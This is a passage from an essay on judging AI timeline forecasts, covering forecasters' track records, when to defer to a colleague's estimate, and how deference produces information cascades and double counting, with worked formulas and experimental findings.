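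| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on revenue. Most expected AI to overtake human workers at every task by 2040, which made them more bullish than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even from that figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have led to a forecast below $20 billion.

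Cotra came third in the organisers' final ranking, which has 413 places according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This is a good result for someone whose job was to form views on AI, but it only shows how she did relative to the others. By her own account she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, and she predicted revenue of about $17 billion. In January 2026, her median prediction for the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she considered her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative". Her forecasts had apparently gone from too bullish to too cautious within a year, so grantmakers should be careful about concluding much from one good year, whether a colleague's or their own.

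When people answered also affected how they ranked. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that had an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall, but 8th among the 138 people who had answered before the announcement.

The survey did less to settle who is right about timelines. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected AI to overtake human workers by 2030 and those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people can predict the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ largely over how well a high benchmark score indicates that AI can do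 real work. If they predict the same score on FrontierMath, the result can't help decide between their views.

### Comparing with outside forecasters

If the grantmaker mostly talks to people in AI safety, she may want to compare her views with those of good forecasters outside the field. Superforecasters are the best known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who finished a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency in the top 2% for accuracy, or who later did very well on a public forecasting site. They tend to stay accurate for several years, at least on geopolitics.

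Superforecasters have a much worse record on AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, they made predictions about threats to humanity and could discuss them with subject experts. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that the superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted a run costing $1 billion by 2025. Another commenter wasn't surprised that superforecasters did worse than forecasting sites popular with people worried about AI, but was surprised by how bad the spending forecast was.

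Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the superforecasters had given this only a 1% chance by then. A commenter corrected him, citing the pages of the tournament report where the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the date is 2025, which means they gave it at least a 5% chance.

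The same discussion includes two other forecasts of the event, 8% from Paul Christiano and 16% from Yudkowsky. To show how much the correction matters, the table gives the Brier score for each forecast and the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

| Probability of IMO gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
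|---|---|---|
| 1% (superforecasters, as Yudkowsky recalled) | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 5% (superforecasters, after the correction) | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.71 | 1.8 |

The Brier score rates 1% and 5% as almost equally bad. The logarithmic score penalizes 1% much more heavily, because a 1% forecast gives the event only a fifth of the probability that a 5% forecast does. I expect a funder that worries about rare disasters to care about this difference, since it has to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. With either score, it would be silly to rank anyone's judgement on this event alone, since it is a single event and all four forecasts were below 50%.

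Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had been telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. A commenter replied that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted much faster progress, because its staff expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A simpler explanation for their low forecasts is that good forecasters often do well by assuming that nothing dramatic will happen, and that assumption worked badly for AI in the early 2020s.

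Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who commissioned forecasts with Open Philanthropy's money, says in the same thread that almost everyone he studied, including some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, was surprised by how quickly AI improved on a set of mathematics problems. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on. A grantmaker reviewing her own misses could therefore ask both how large they were and what she changed afterwards.

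The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel funded through a call for proposals that Cotra launched at Open Philanthropy. The institute asks experts, economists and superforecasters detailed questions about AI, with deadlines from a few months to many years away. Cotra hopes people will explain how such predictions follow from their longer-run views of AI, so that others can check over time whose view was closer. She thinks this might be the most flexible tool available.

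A grantmaker could answer some of the panel's questions herself and look into those where her answers differ most from the panel's. But she shouldn't simply adopt the panel's answers, given how badly superforecasters did on training costs in 2022. She also needs to check what the panellists were asked. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader noticed that the institute had presented some results as the probabilities of different scenarios, when it had asked panellists to predict how a group would vote on which scenario matched best. A panellist who expects 55% of voters to pick a scenario doesn't necessarily give it a 55% chance. The institute changed its wording.

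### Asking critics to attack the view

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that challenged its thinking about AI. Yudkowsky claims that all the money predictably went to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, and that the truth lay in the other direction. He thinks the organisation was pretending to be daring while rewarding disagreement it found comfortable.

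The commenter who answered Yudkowsky didn't dispute his description of the winners, but thought the contest was weak evidence. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had only run it because the FTX Foundation had started a similar one and then collapsed, and that staff hadn't seemed excited about the entries. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky's kind of explanation was too easy to produce. If the prizes had gone to people predicting doom by 2027, a cynic could have said that Open Philanthropy wanted to make its own views look moderate.

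The winners alone can't settle this, because if nine out of ten good entries argued for longer timelines, fair judges would mostly have rewarded longer timelines. Better evidence would be whether the judges passed over strong entries that argued for shorter ones, and whether any entry changed a grant. A funder that runs another contest could ask staff to write down their probabilities before and after they read the entries.

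Open Philanthropy also asked experts to review its big reports before it published them, which can take a long time. According to someone who worked on Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might take off, he had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking whether the results held up under different assumptions, and the report came out early in 2023. His colleagues could have used the rough version a year earlier.

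Critics sometimes test a view without the author's invitation. In 2022 a small team *red-teamed* one of Karnofsky's posts on timelines, meaning they deliberately looked for its weaknesses. Karnofsky had given transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The team asked whether he had read his sources correctly, whether his numbers followed from them, and whether he had picked a fair set. They took three sources that gave probabilities and fitted a curve to each one's figures for 2036 and 2100.

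| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's post | over 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Survey of AI experts (fitted) | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Bio anchors (fitted) | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Open Philanthropy's "semi-informative priors" report (fitted) | 8% | 11% | 18% |

The team concluded that his forecast was consistent with the sources and seemed reasonable. Their own figures for 2060 are all below his 50%, probably because the fitted curves are faulty. Cotra's median was 2050, so bio anchors should give more than 50% by 2060, but the fitted curve gives 40%. A reader also noticed that the team had swapped Cotra's most conservative and most aggressive medians in a table, and the team corrected the error.

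The team did find some weaknesses. Karnofsky hadn't explained how much weight he gave each source, and his definition of transformative AI was so vague that his numbers were hard to compare with anyone else's. Six of the nine pieces in his summary table came from Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive, but the team still considered the sources representative.

Karnofsky has since moved his median almost thirty years earlier, to about 2031. The red team had mostly checked whether his conclusion followed from his evidence, and it did. They hadn't tried to check whether bio anchors or the expert survey was right, which turned out to matter far more. A grantmaker who asks colleagues to red-team her timeline should probably have them check the one or two inputs that affect the date most, and let them skip the arithmetic.

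### Only one outcome, many years away

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and its arrival won't prove most people's forecasts wrong. Cotra's 2020 report gave it an 18% chance of arriving by 2036. Suppose a colleague had said 50%. If it arrives in 2035, fifteen years of waiting will have produced evidence that favours the colleague by only 50 to 18, or less than three to one. People can also disagree about whether a forecast was wrong. One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread has a median of 2045 and still considers 2050 a reasonable median under Cotra's definition, whereas Scott Alexander has dismissed the 2050s.

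Predictions about the next year or two are the best substitute, but only if people with different timelines would make different predictions. Suppose the grantmaker thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive around 2030 (the fast path) or around 2040 (the slow path). She gives AI an 80% chance of reaching a time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027 on the fast path, and a 40% chance on the slow one. If AI reaches it, her probability for the fast path should rise to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. But if she'd give 80% on both paths, she can't learn from the result which path AI is on, however well her prediction scores.

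Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how one could test someone else's forecast. Its author thinks Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is very unlikely to come true, at around 6%, but gives the company some credit for making it. The post defines what would count as success and describes what would have to happen first. The author wishes Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions, because colleagues could then have started checking them long before 2027.

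Even these can take years to check. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. A grantmaker who writes down twenty predictions in her first month may have a useful record by her third year, but she will already have recommended many grants by then.

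## When should someone trust a colleague's view over their own?

Suppose the grantmaker, who has no forecasting record yet, has concluded that transformative AI is about 5 years away, while a senior colleague who has studied the question for a decade says 20. They have discussed it, and neither has changed their mind. She now has to decide how far to move her estimate towards his.

### The case for deferring

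*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one *epistemic peer*, meaning someone equally good at judging the question.

Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their reasons, Adam still gives it a probability of 80% and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, an outsider, knows only these two numbers and has no reason to favour either person, so he should say 60%. If they had the same argument about ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so they should say 60% too. Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Adam's 80% already includes what he made of them, so he would count them twice if they led him to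 favour his own number.

The argument gets stronger with more peers. If their errors are independent, the average of ten estimates typically has about a third of the error of one estimate. When the other person is an expert, Lewis would move well past the midpoint toward the expert's view. He compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who can see the clock learns nothing more from the sundial.

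People give many reasons for not deferring to experts, and Lewis doubts most of them. Economists know the textbook argument against a minimum wage and still disagree, though students who learn it may think it settles the matter. When others object that the experts are biased or have a poor record, Lewis asks "How are you better?", since an amateur may have the same biases and know less. Even people known for being right against the consensus seem to him to be wrong more often than not, although they beat chance.

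If the grantmaker has evidence that her colleague lacks, Lewis would have her estimate what he'd think once he saw it, and then show it to him. The philosopher Adam Elga reaches a similar conclusion in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He imagines trusting a weather forecaster who doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should adopt the chance of rain she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her actual forecast of 5%. So if the grantmaker has just watched AI agents finish a week-long project, she should ask her colleague what his date would be given that.

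Elga also has his own argument for giving peers equal weight. Two friends judge a series of horse races, and each initially considers the other equally reliable. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she'll believe that she got about seventy of them right and conclude that she is much the better judge, even though nobody has told her who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that she should have been 50% confident each time.

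### Who counts as a peer?

Giving a colleague's view equal weight doesn't always mean meeting in the middle. Elga discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably stay confident, because before doing the sums she'd have said that if they disagreed and his answer looked insane to her, he had probably made the mistake. Elga's rule is that her confidence in her answer should match what she would have judged beforehand, without using her reasoning about the disputed question.

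This matters a lot in political and moral disputes. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. She therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is, and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

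Disagreements about AI timelines are often like this. Someone who says 5 years and someone who says 20 probably also disagree about what benchmark scores mean and how fast an economy can grow. If the grantmaker thinks her colleague is wrong about those too, under Elga's rule she can discount his date. But he can discount hers in the same way, and both will mostly listen to people who already agree with them. Elga accepts that the people we count as peers on controversial questions tend to share our views. This is a particular problem for a funder that hires for shared values.

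The advice is also puzzling when applied to itself. Lewis says that only a minority of philosophers share his kind of view, so deferring to philosophers in general would mean abandoning it. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, and admits that this is inelegant. Elga (2010) defends the same sort of exception in *How to disagree about how to disagree*.

### Going back to the evidence

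In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly thinks that giving both peers' opinions equal weight ignores too much of the evidence. He imagines two peers with the same evidence, one of whom gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%. The evidence supports 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the peer who judged the evidence correctly moves as far as the one who misjudged it. Kelly agrees that the peer who was right might become a little less sure of herself. But they still have the original evidence as well as their two opinions about it, and he thinks a reasonable belief should depend on all of it. He calls this the Total Evidence View.

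In his other example, two people nearly agree. Their evidence supports 30%, but one says 70% and the other 90%. After comparing notes, they settle on 80%. According to the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable estimate for both, even though neither had a good reason for anything close to it. Two grantmakers who have misread the same chart of AI progress could reassure each other the same way.

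The difficulty with Kelly's view is that the person who misread the evidence usually feels as sure as the person who didn't, so the grantmaker can't tell from the disagreement which of them she is. But she and her colleague can review the evidence together and look for the step where they disagree. If he thinks AI must handle year-long projects before it is transformative and she thinks month-long ones are enough, they may learn more from arguing about that than from averaging their estimates of 5 and 20.

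Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If two people differ slightly and each considers the other's number reasonable, he sees no reason why either must change. Lewis suspects that critics of splitting the difference are often defending a person's right to keep her opinion, rather than claiming that keeping it will make her more accurate. A funder mostly cares about accuracy, and averaging two reasonable estimates can reduce the expected error even if neither person is obliged to change.

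### What colleagues lose when someone copies

A person who defers may be right more often and still make her group worse at finding the truth. In *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief*, Hazlett (2016) responds to the charge that preferring to think for oneself is selfish or egotistical. He argues that beliefs held without deference have some value for society, although other considerations can outweigh that value.

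A related paper, Hazlett's *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, is about beliefs that people hold because someone told them. He distinguishes these from deference, but the argument works for both. In his example, a villain holds a group hostage and will free them if they solve a difficult arithmetic problem. All of them are fairly good at arithmetic, so they agree to work separately and compare answers. Elinor finds maths dull, so she watches lectures instead and copies her neighbour's answer.

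Suppose three hostages each have a 70% chance of getting the right answer, and they decide by majority vote. If they work independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If Elinor copies her neighbour's answer, their shared answer always wins, so the group is right only 70% of the time. Her own answer is as likely to be right as if she had done the work, so she has no reason of her own to notice that the group does worse.

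The same loss occurs without a vote when an investigator adopts the approver's timeline. But Hazlett's argument holds only if the people thinking for themselves are competent. If the investigator's guesses about AI are no better than chance, her colleagues lose nothing when she copies the approver's.

### A formula for two estimates

Lewis thinks she should move further towards the views of people who are better judges, and Hazlett's hostage example shows why it matters whether two people's errors are independent. A standard formula for combining estimates accounts for both how good each judge is and how independent their errors are.

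It helps to measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where saying 10 years when the truth is 20 counts the same as saying 20 when the truth is 40. Let *a* be the typical size of the grantmaker's errors on this scale (their standard deviation), *b* the typical size of her colleague's, and *r* the correlation between them. Assume that neither of them tends to be too early or too late. If she gives her own estimate a weight of *w* and his a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

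*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*b*² − *rab*) ÷ (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*).

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, she is typically off by a factor of about 2.2 and he by a factor of about 1.5. If their errors are independent, *r* is 0 and her weight is 0.16 ÷ 0.80, or 0.2. Her 5 years and his 20 then combine to 5^0.2 × 20^0.8, or about 15 years. The combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.36, compared with 0.4 for his alone, so he could improve his estimate by listening to her even though she is a much worse forecaster.

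If *r* is 0.5, her weight falls to zero and the best estimate is his 20. This is what would happen if she had started from his estimate and added mistakes of her own, so he would learn nothing from her number.

The table shows how the answer changes with his skill and the correlation, keeping her typical error at 0.8.

| Colleague's typical error | Her weight if *r* = 0 | Combined estimate | Her weight if *r* = 0.5 | Combined estimate |
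|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 10.0 years | 0.50 | 10.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 12.1 years | 0.23 | 14.5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 15.2 years | 0 | 20.0 years |

The top row covers two peers, who each get a weight of one half whatever the correlation. Even then, "meeting in the middle" is ambiguous. The midpoint of 5 and 20 is 12.5 on an ordinary scale but 10 on a logarithmic one. *What is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows that several obvious ways of making equal weight precise for probabilities don't work.

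If their errors are more highly correlated, the weight on her estimate can become negative, and the best estimate is then further from hers than his is. Nobody knows the correlation between two people's errors well enough to act on that.

### Do the assumptions hold for timelines?

The formula needs three numbers, but the grantmaker can't measure any of them for AI timelines because nobody has a track record on an event that hasn't happened.

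The size of people's revisions gives a rough idea of the size of their errors. When Ajeya Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, it went from 28 years away to 18, a change of about 0.44 on the logarithmic scale. Holden Karnofsky's move from about 2060 to about 2031 is a change of nearly 1.8, counting from 2025. If their revised dates are closer to the truth, then 0.4 is too low an estimate of an admired expert's typical error.

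This isn't yet a reason for the grantmaker to trust herself more. The weight on her own view depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so it stays at 0.2 if both errors are twice as large as she thought. She would need some reason to think the expert's advantage over her is smaller than she assumed, so she faces a version of Lewis's question, "How are you better?"

It's also hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. For AI timelines, the candidates include machine learning researchers, economists and professional forecasters, and each group knows only part of what matters. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback people get from the world, and whether they'd find out if they were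 wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who can discover that a proof fails. He also defers to people only within their expertise, so he would trust a Cambridge professor about mathematics but not about how best to teach it.

By that standard, the grantmaker should trust someone who measures AI systems every month on what those systems can do now, but less on how quickly companies will adopt them. Lewis describes a similar compromise, in which a person decides for herself which considerations matter and defers to experts on each one. She would defer separately on the doubling time and the speed of adoption, rather than on the date.

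She also needs to know what the expert really believes. *Dangers of deference* warns that people sometimes act for public relations, and that people who defer to them can end up adopting beliefs that were only for show. The AI timeline a colleague gives on a conference panel may therefore be a poor guide to the one he'd bet on.

People who forecast AI tend to use the same few sources. If the grantmaker and her colleague both relied on bio anchors and METR's time horizons, any flaw in those would push both their dates the same way. Suppose this raises *r* to 0.8, with her typical error still at 0.8. If his typical error is also 0.8, her own estimate should get half the weight. If his is 0.7, her weight drops to 0.18, and at 0.64 it reaches zero. She can't measure such small differences in skill, but they hardly matter, because averaging two equally good estimates with a correlation of 0.8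 reduces the typical error by only 5%, compared with 29% if the errors are independent. She would gain more by finding a competent person who has used different evidence than by working out exactly how much to trust her colleague.

### What people do with advice in experiments

Psychologists have mostly found that people defer too little. In experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, published in 2000, participants estimated the dates of historical events, then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. When revising, they gave their own opinions more weight than the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this *egocentric discounting*, and suggested that people do it because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for their adviser's. In a more recent meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues, people in this kind of experiment moved about 40% of the way towards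 the advice on average. Under the formula, they should move 50% of the way if the adviser is a peer, and further if the adviser is much better than they are.

The economist Georg Weizsäcker asked in a 2010 meta-study whether people follow others when they should. He combined 13 experiments in which participants took turns guessing which of two possibilities was true. Each had a private clue and could see the earlier guesses. The combined data let him work out when a participant would have done better to ignore her own clue and follow the others. In those situations, participants earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than random guessing would have earned. On average, they went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, though anything above even odds would have justified it.

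These results should worry a confident grantmaker who has done her own forecast and finds her colleague's date obviously too late. They are weaker evidence about a junior employee facing an expert she admires. The advisers in such experiments are usually strangers with no special standing, and nobody's career depends on agreeing with them. Participants usually form an opinion before they see the advice, but a new employee may hear her manager's date before she has thought about her own. Everyone in Weizsäcker's experiments also had a private clue, whereas a new grantmaker's "own" view may consist of things her colleagues recently told her.

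The same person could defer too little on a question she has studied and too much on one she hasn't. If she formed an independent estimate and then moved only 40% of the way towards her colleague's, she probably didn't move far enough. If she anchored on his date without first forming an estimate, that isn't egocentric discounting, because she had no view of her own to give too much weight to.

### Acting on one view and reporting another

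Lewis accepts many of Hazlett's concerns. If everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. He suggests that people keep both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. Adam should bet according to his 60%, but it is usually more helpful to tell others his original 80%. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks people like him should reach their own conclusions about economic models but carry out the consensus policy if made dictator. Nanda similarly tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

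The formula shows how much of a grantmaker's evidence her colleague loses if she reports only the view she acts on. Suppose again that their errors are independent, and that her typical error is 0.8 and his is 0.4. Both should end up at about 15 years. If she tells him her independent impression, 5, he gives it a weight of 0.2 and gets 15. But if she tells him 15 and he takes this for her independent impression, he gives it the same weight and gets about 19. Her 15 already includes his opinion, so he counts his opinion twice and her evidence barely affects his estimate.

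Keeping two views removes much of the conflict between Lewis and Hazlett, since a grantmaker can act on the more accurate view and share the more informative one with her colleagues. She still has to decide how much weight to give each estimate, so this doesn't settle Kelly's disagreement with Elga. Keeping two views also takes time, and some people may find it hard to keep working on a view they expect to be wrong. Lewis wonders whether researchers need some overconfidence to do their best work.

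At least on a single grant, a grantmaker can defer partly to a colleague and still report her own view. If her analysis puts AI timelines at 5 years and her colleague estimates 20, she could plan around 15 and tell the approver that her own estimate is 5. If she has no analysis of her own, only a few doubts about her colleague's 20, she can tell the approver that too, so that he doesn't mistake her view for a second opinion.

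## How does deference turn a few people's estimates into a consensus?

If a grantmaker presents her manager's AI timeline estimate as her own, an approver may think he has two independent estimates when he has only one. Much more information can be lost in a larger group, even if everyone is honest and reasons correctly. The extreme case is an *information cascade*, in which people decide one after another, each sensibly copies those before her, and further agreement adds no evidence.

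### How a cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled people who take turns to adopt or reject something. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose nine grantmakers take turns saying whether a new research agenda is worth funding. Before anyone looked into it, the agenda was as likely to be good as bad. Each grantmaker has privately found a clue that points the right way 70% of the time.

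Ana speaks first. She has only her own clue to go on, and it is favourable, so she says yes.

Bilal can tell from Ana's answer that her clue was favourable. If his is favourable too, he says yes. If it's unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says yes.

Chloe's clue is unfavourable. She knows that Ana's was favourable and that Bilal's probably was too, though he may have tossed a coin. Together, their answers slightly outweigh her clue, leaving a 57% chance that the agenda is good, so she says yes despite her own evidence.

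Dev learns nothing from Chloe's answer, because she would have said yes whatever her clue was. He is in the same position, so he says yes too, and so do the other five. All nine agree, but their agreement reflects only Ana's clue and, less reliably, Bilal's.

If Ana and Bilal had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Chloe would have relied on her own clue. A cascade begins once two more people have given one answer than the other. With these clues, there is a 79% chance that the first two speakers will start a cascade, and one will almost certainly have started by the tenth speaker.

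The cascade can easily be the wrong one. If *p* is the probability that a clue is right, the probability of ending up in the wrong cascade is

(2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − 2*p* + 2*p*²).

At *p* = 0.7 this is about 25%. If the nine had written down their answers separately and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

| How often each clue is right | One person is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of nine separate answers is wrong |
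|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |

If each person is right 70% of the time, a cascade of any length is only slightly more reliable than Ana alone. It is less reliable than a majority vote among three people who answered separately, which would be wrong 22% of the time.

A new colleague who hears nine people say yes may take their answers for nine separate judgements, which would justify being more than 99.9% sure that the agenda is good. Given how they reached their answers, she should be 75% sure.

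Cascades are also fragile, because they start from little evidence. Suppose a hundred people have said yes, and then someone publishes a result that counts against the agenda and is about as reliable as one person's clue. The next person with an unfavourable clue will put the chance that the agenda is good at 36% and say no. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain fads. If a whole organisation suddenly changes its mind, the old consensus may have been so weak that modest new evidence was enough to overturn it.

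*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the model, describes what happens when the first speaker knows slightly more or slightly less than the rest. Suppose everyone else's clues are still right 70% of the time. If Ana's is right 71% of the time, Bilal will follow her even when his own clue points the other way, and so will everybody after him. The group will then be wrong whenever she is, which is 29% of the time. If hers is right only 69% of the time, Bilal will trust his own clue, the others can learn from both of them, and the group will be wrong about 20% of the time. A slightly better-informed first speaker can therefore make the group less accurate, which should worry a team whose best-informed member usually speaks first.

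### Do people really copy like this?

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model with two urns. Participants couldn't see which urn the experimenters were using, but each received a private draw from it. They then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. When the first guesses agreed, later participants could rationally ignore their own draws and copy those guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were rational.

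Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, as in proceedings where people have an incentive to match everyone else's reports. They observed substantial cascades in that version too. Agreement is even weaker evidence in such a setting, because people can be rewarded for copying the majority even when it is wrong.

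Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, questioned whether laboratory cascades were real. They ran an expanded version of the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the deductions involved. Weizsäcker's meta-study found that people copy others too little, going against their own clue only when the odds that it is wrong are about two to one.

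This stubbornness would help the nine grantmakers. Under a two-to-one rule, Bilal would follow his own clue when it conflicted with Ana's, instead of tossing a coin, so his answer would always reveal his clue. If he and Ana both said yes and Chloe's clue was unfavourable, the odds that her clue was wrong would be 2.3 to one, just enough for her to copy them. A cascade would still start, but it would be wrong about 16% of the time instead of 25%. Chloe and those after her would often do better by deferring sooner, but whoever spoke later would do worse.

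The model fits yes-or-no decisions about grants better than it fits AI timelines. If each of the nine had stated an exact probability, the others could have worked out the clue behind it, and the group would have kept everyone's evidence. Colleagues can also explain their reasons. In the model, if people could see earlier clues as well as choices, a long enough run of contrary clues would change the group's behaviour. With timelines, the more common problem is probably that people hear the same estimate from several colleagues and count it several times.

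### What are ten matching opinions worth?

Suppose ten colleagues, all equally good at forecasting, give similar dates for transformative AI. Let *s* be the typical size of one person's error and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. If none of them tends to be too early or too late, the expected squared error of their average is

*s*² × (1 + 9*r*) ÷ 10.

The average of *m* people with independent errors has an expected squared error of *s*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

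*m* = 10 ÷ (1 + 9*r*),

which is how many independent opinions the ten are worth. For *n* people, the number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between errors | What 10 people are worth | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten people's opinions provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and asking ninety more people barely helps. For any correlation *r*, the limit is 1 ÷ *r* independent opinions no matter how many people are asked, which is two in this case.

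People's errors can have a correlation of 0.5 even if nobody copies blindly. Suppose each of the ten makes her own forecast, which is as good as Ajeya Cotra's and independent of it, and then moves halfway towards Cotra's date. This is reasonable, and it makes each of them more accurate. But Cotra's date now makes up half of everyone's answer, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the ten revised dates gives Cotra's forecast half the weight and each of the others a twentieth, so it is only as accurate as the average of 3.6 of the eleven original forecasts.

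Nobody can work out *r* from the answers alone. Ten people might agree because they all relied on Cotra, or because the evidence was clear and each of them understood it. To tell which, a grantmaker has to find out how they arrived at their dates.

### How well people notice double counting

Even people who know exactly where their information came from often count it twice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

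In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best guess from this information is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each number after the first is the average of the original estimate and A's estimate of 12. Someone who simply averaged these four numbers would answer 9.88, because A's estimate would get a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

The true number happened to be 10, so double counting would have helped in that round. In another round, the true number was 10,000 and A's estimate was 2,543. The best guess was about 7,200, but simple averaging gave about 4,900. Double counting makes people too dependent on whether the shared source is right, but it doesn't push them consistently too high or too low. By the weights above, their typical error would be about a third larger.

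The experiment had 47 people in each group. Enke and Zimmermann scored them on a scale from 0, for handling the overlap correctly, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other group. Raising the payments hardly changed the medians, which were then 0.65 and 0.02. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, either working out the original estimates or treating the averages as if they were independent.

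These participants had read detailed instructions about how the computers produced the numbers. They had to answer control questions about the process before starting, and they had five minutes for each round. A grantmaker who hears four estimated dates over lunch doesn't have a diagram showing who has talked to whom.

However, people can avoid this mistake. In a simpler version with only two messages, the median fell to 0. When the same people worked through both the overlapping and the independent versions, Enke and Zimmermann found that the vast majority gave rational answers. They could do the arithmetic, but many hadn't noticed in the main experiment that they needed to. So the hardest part for a grantmaker may be thinking to ask where each colleague's date came from.

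### Does seeing other people's estimates make a group worse?

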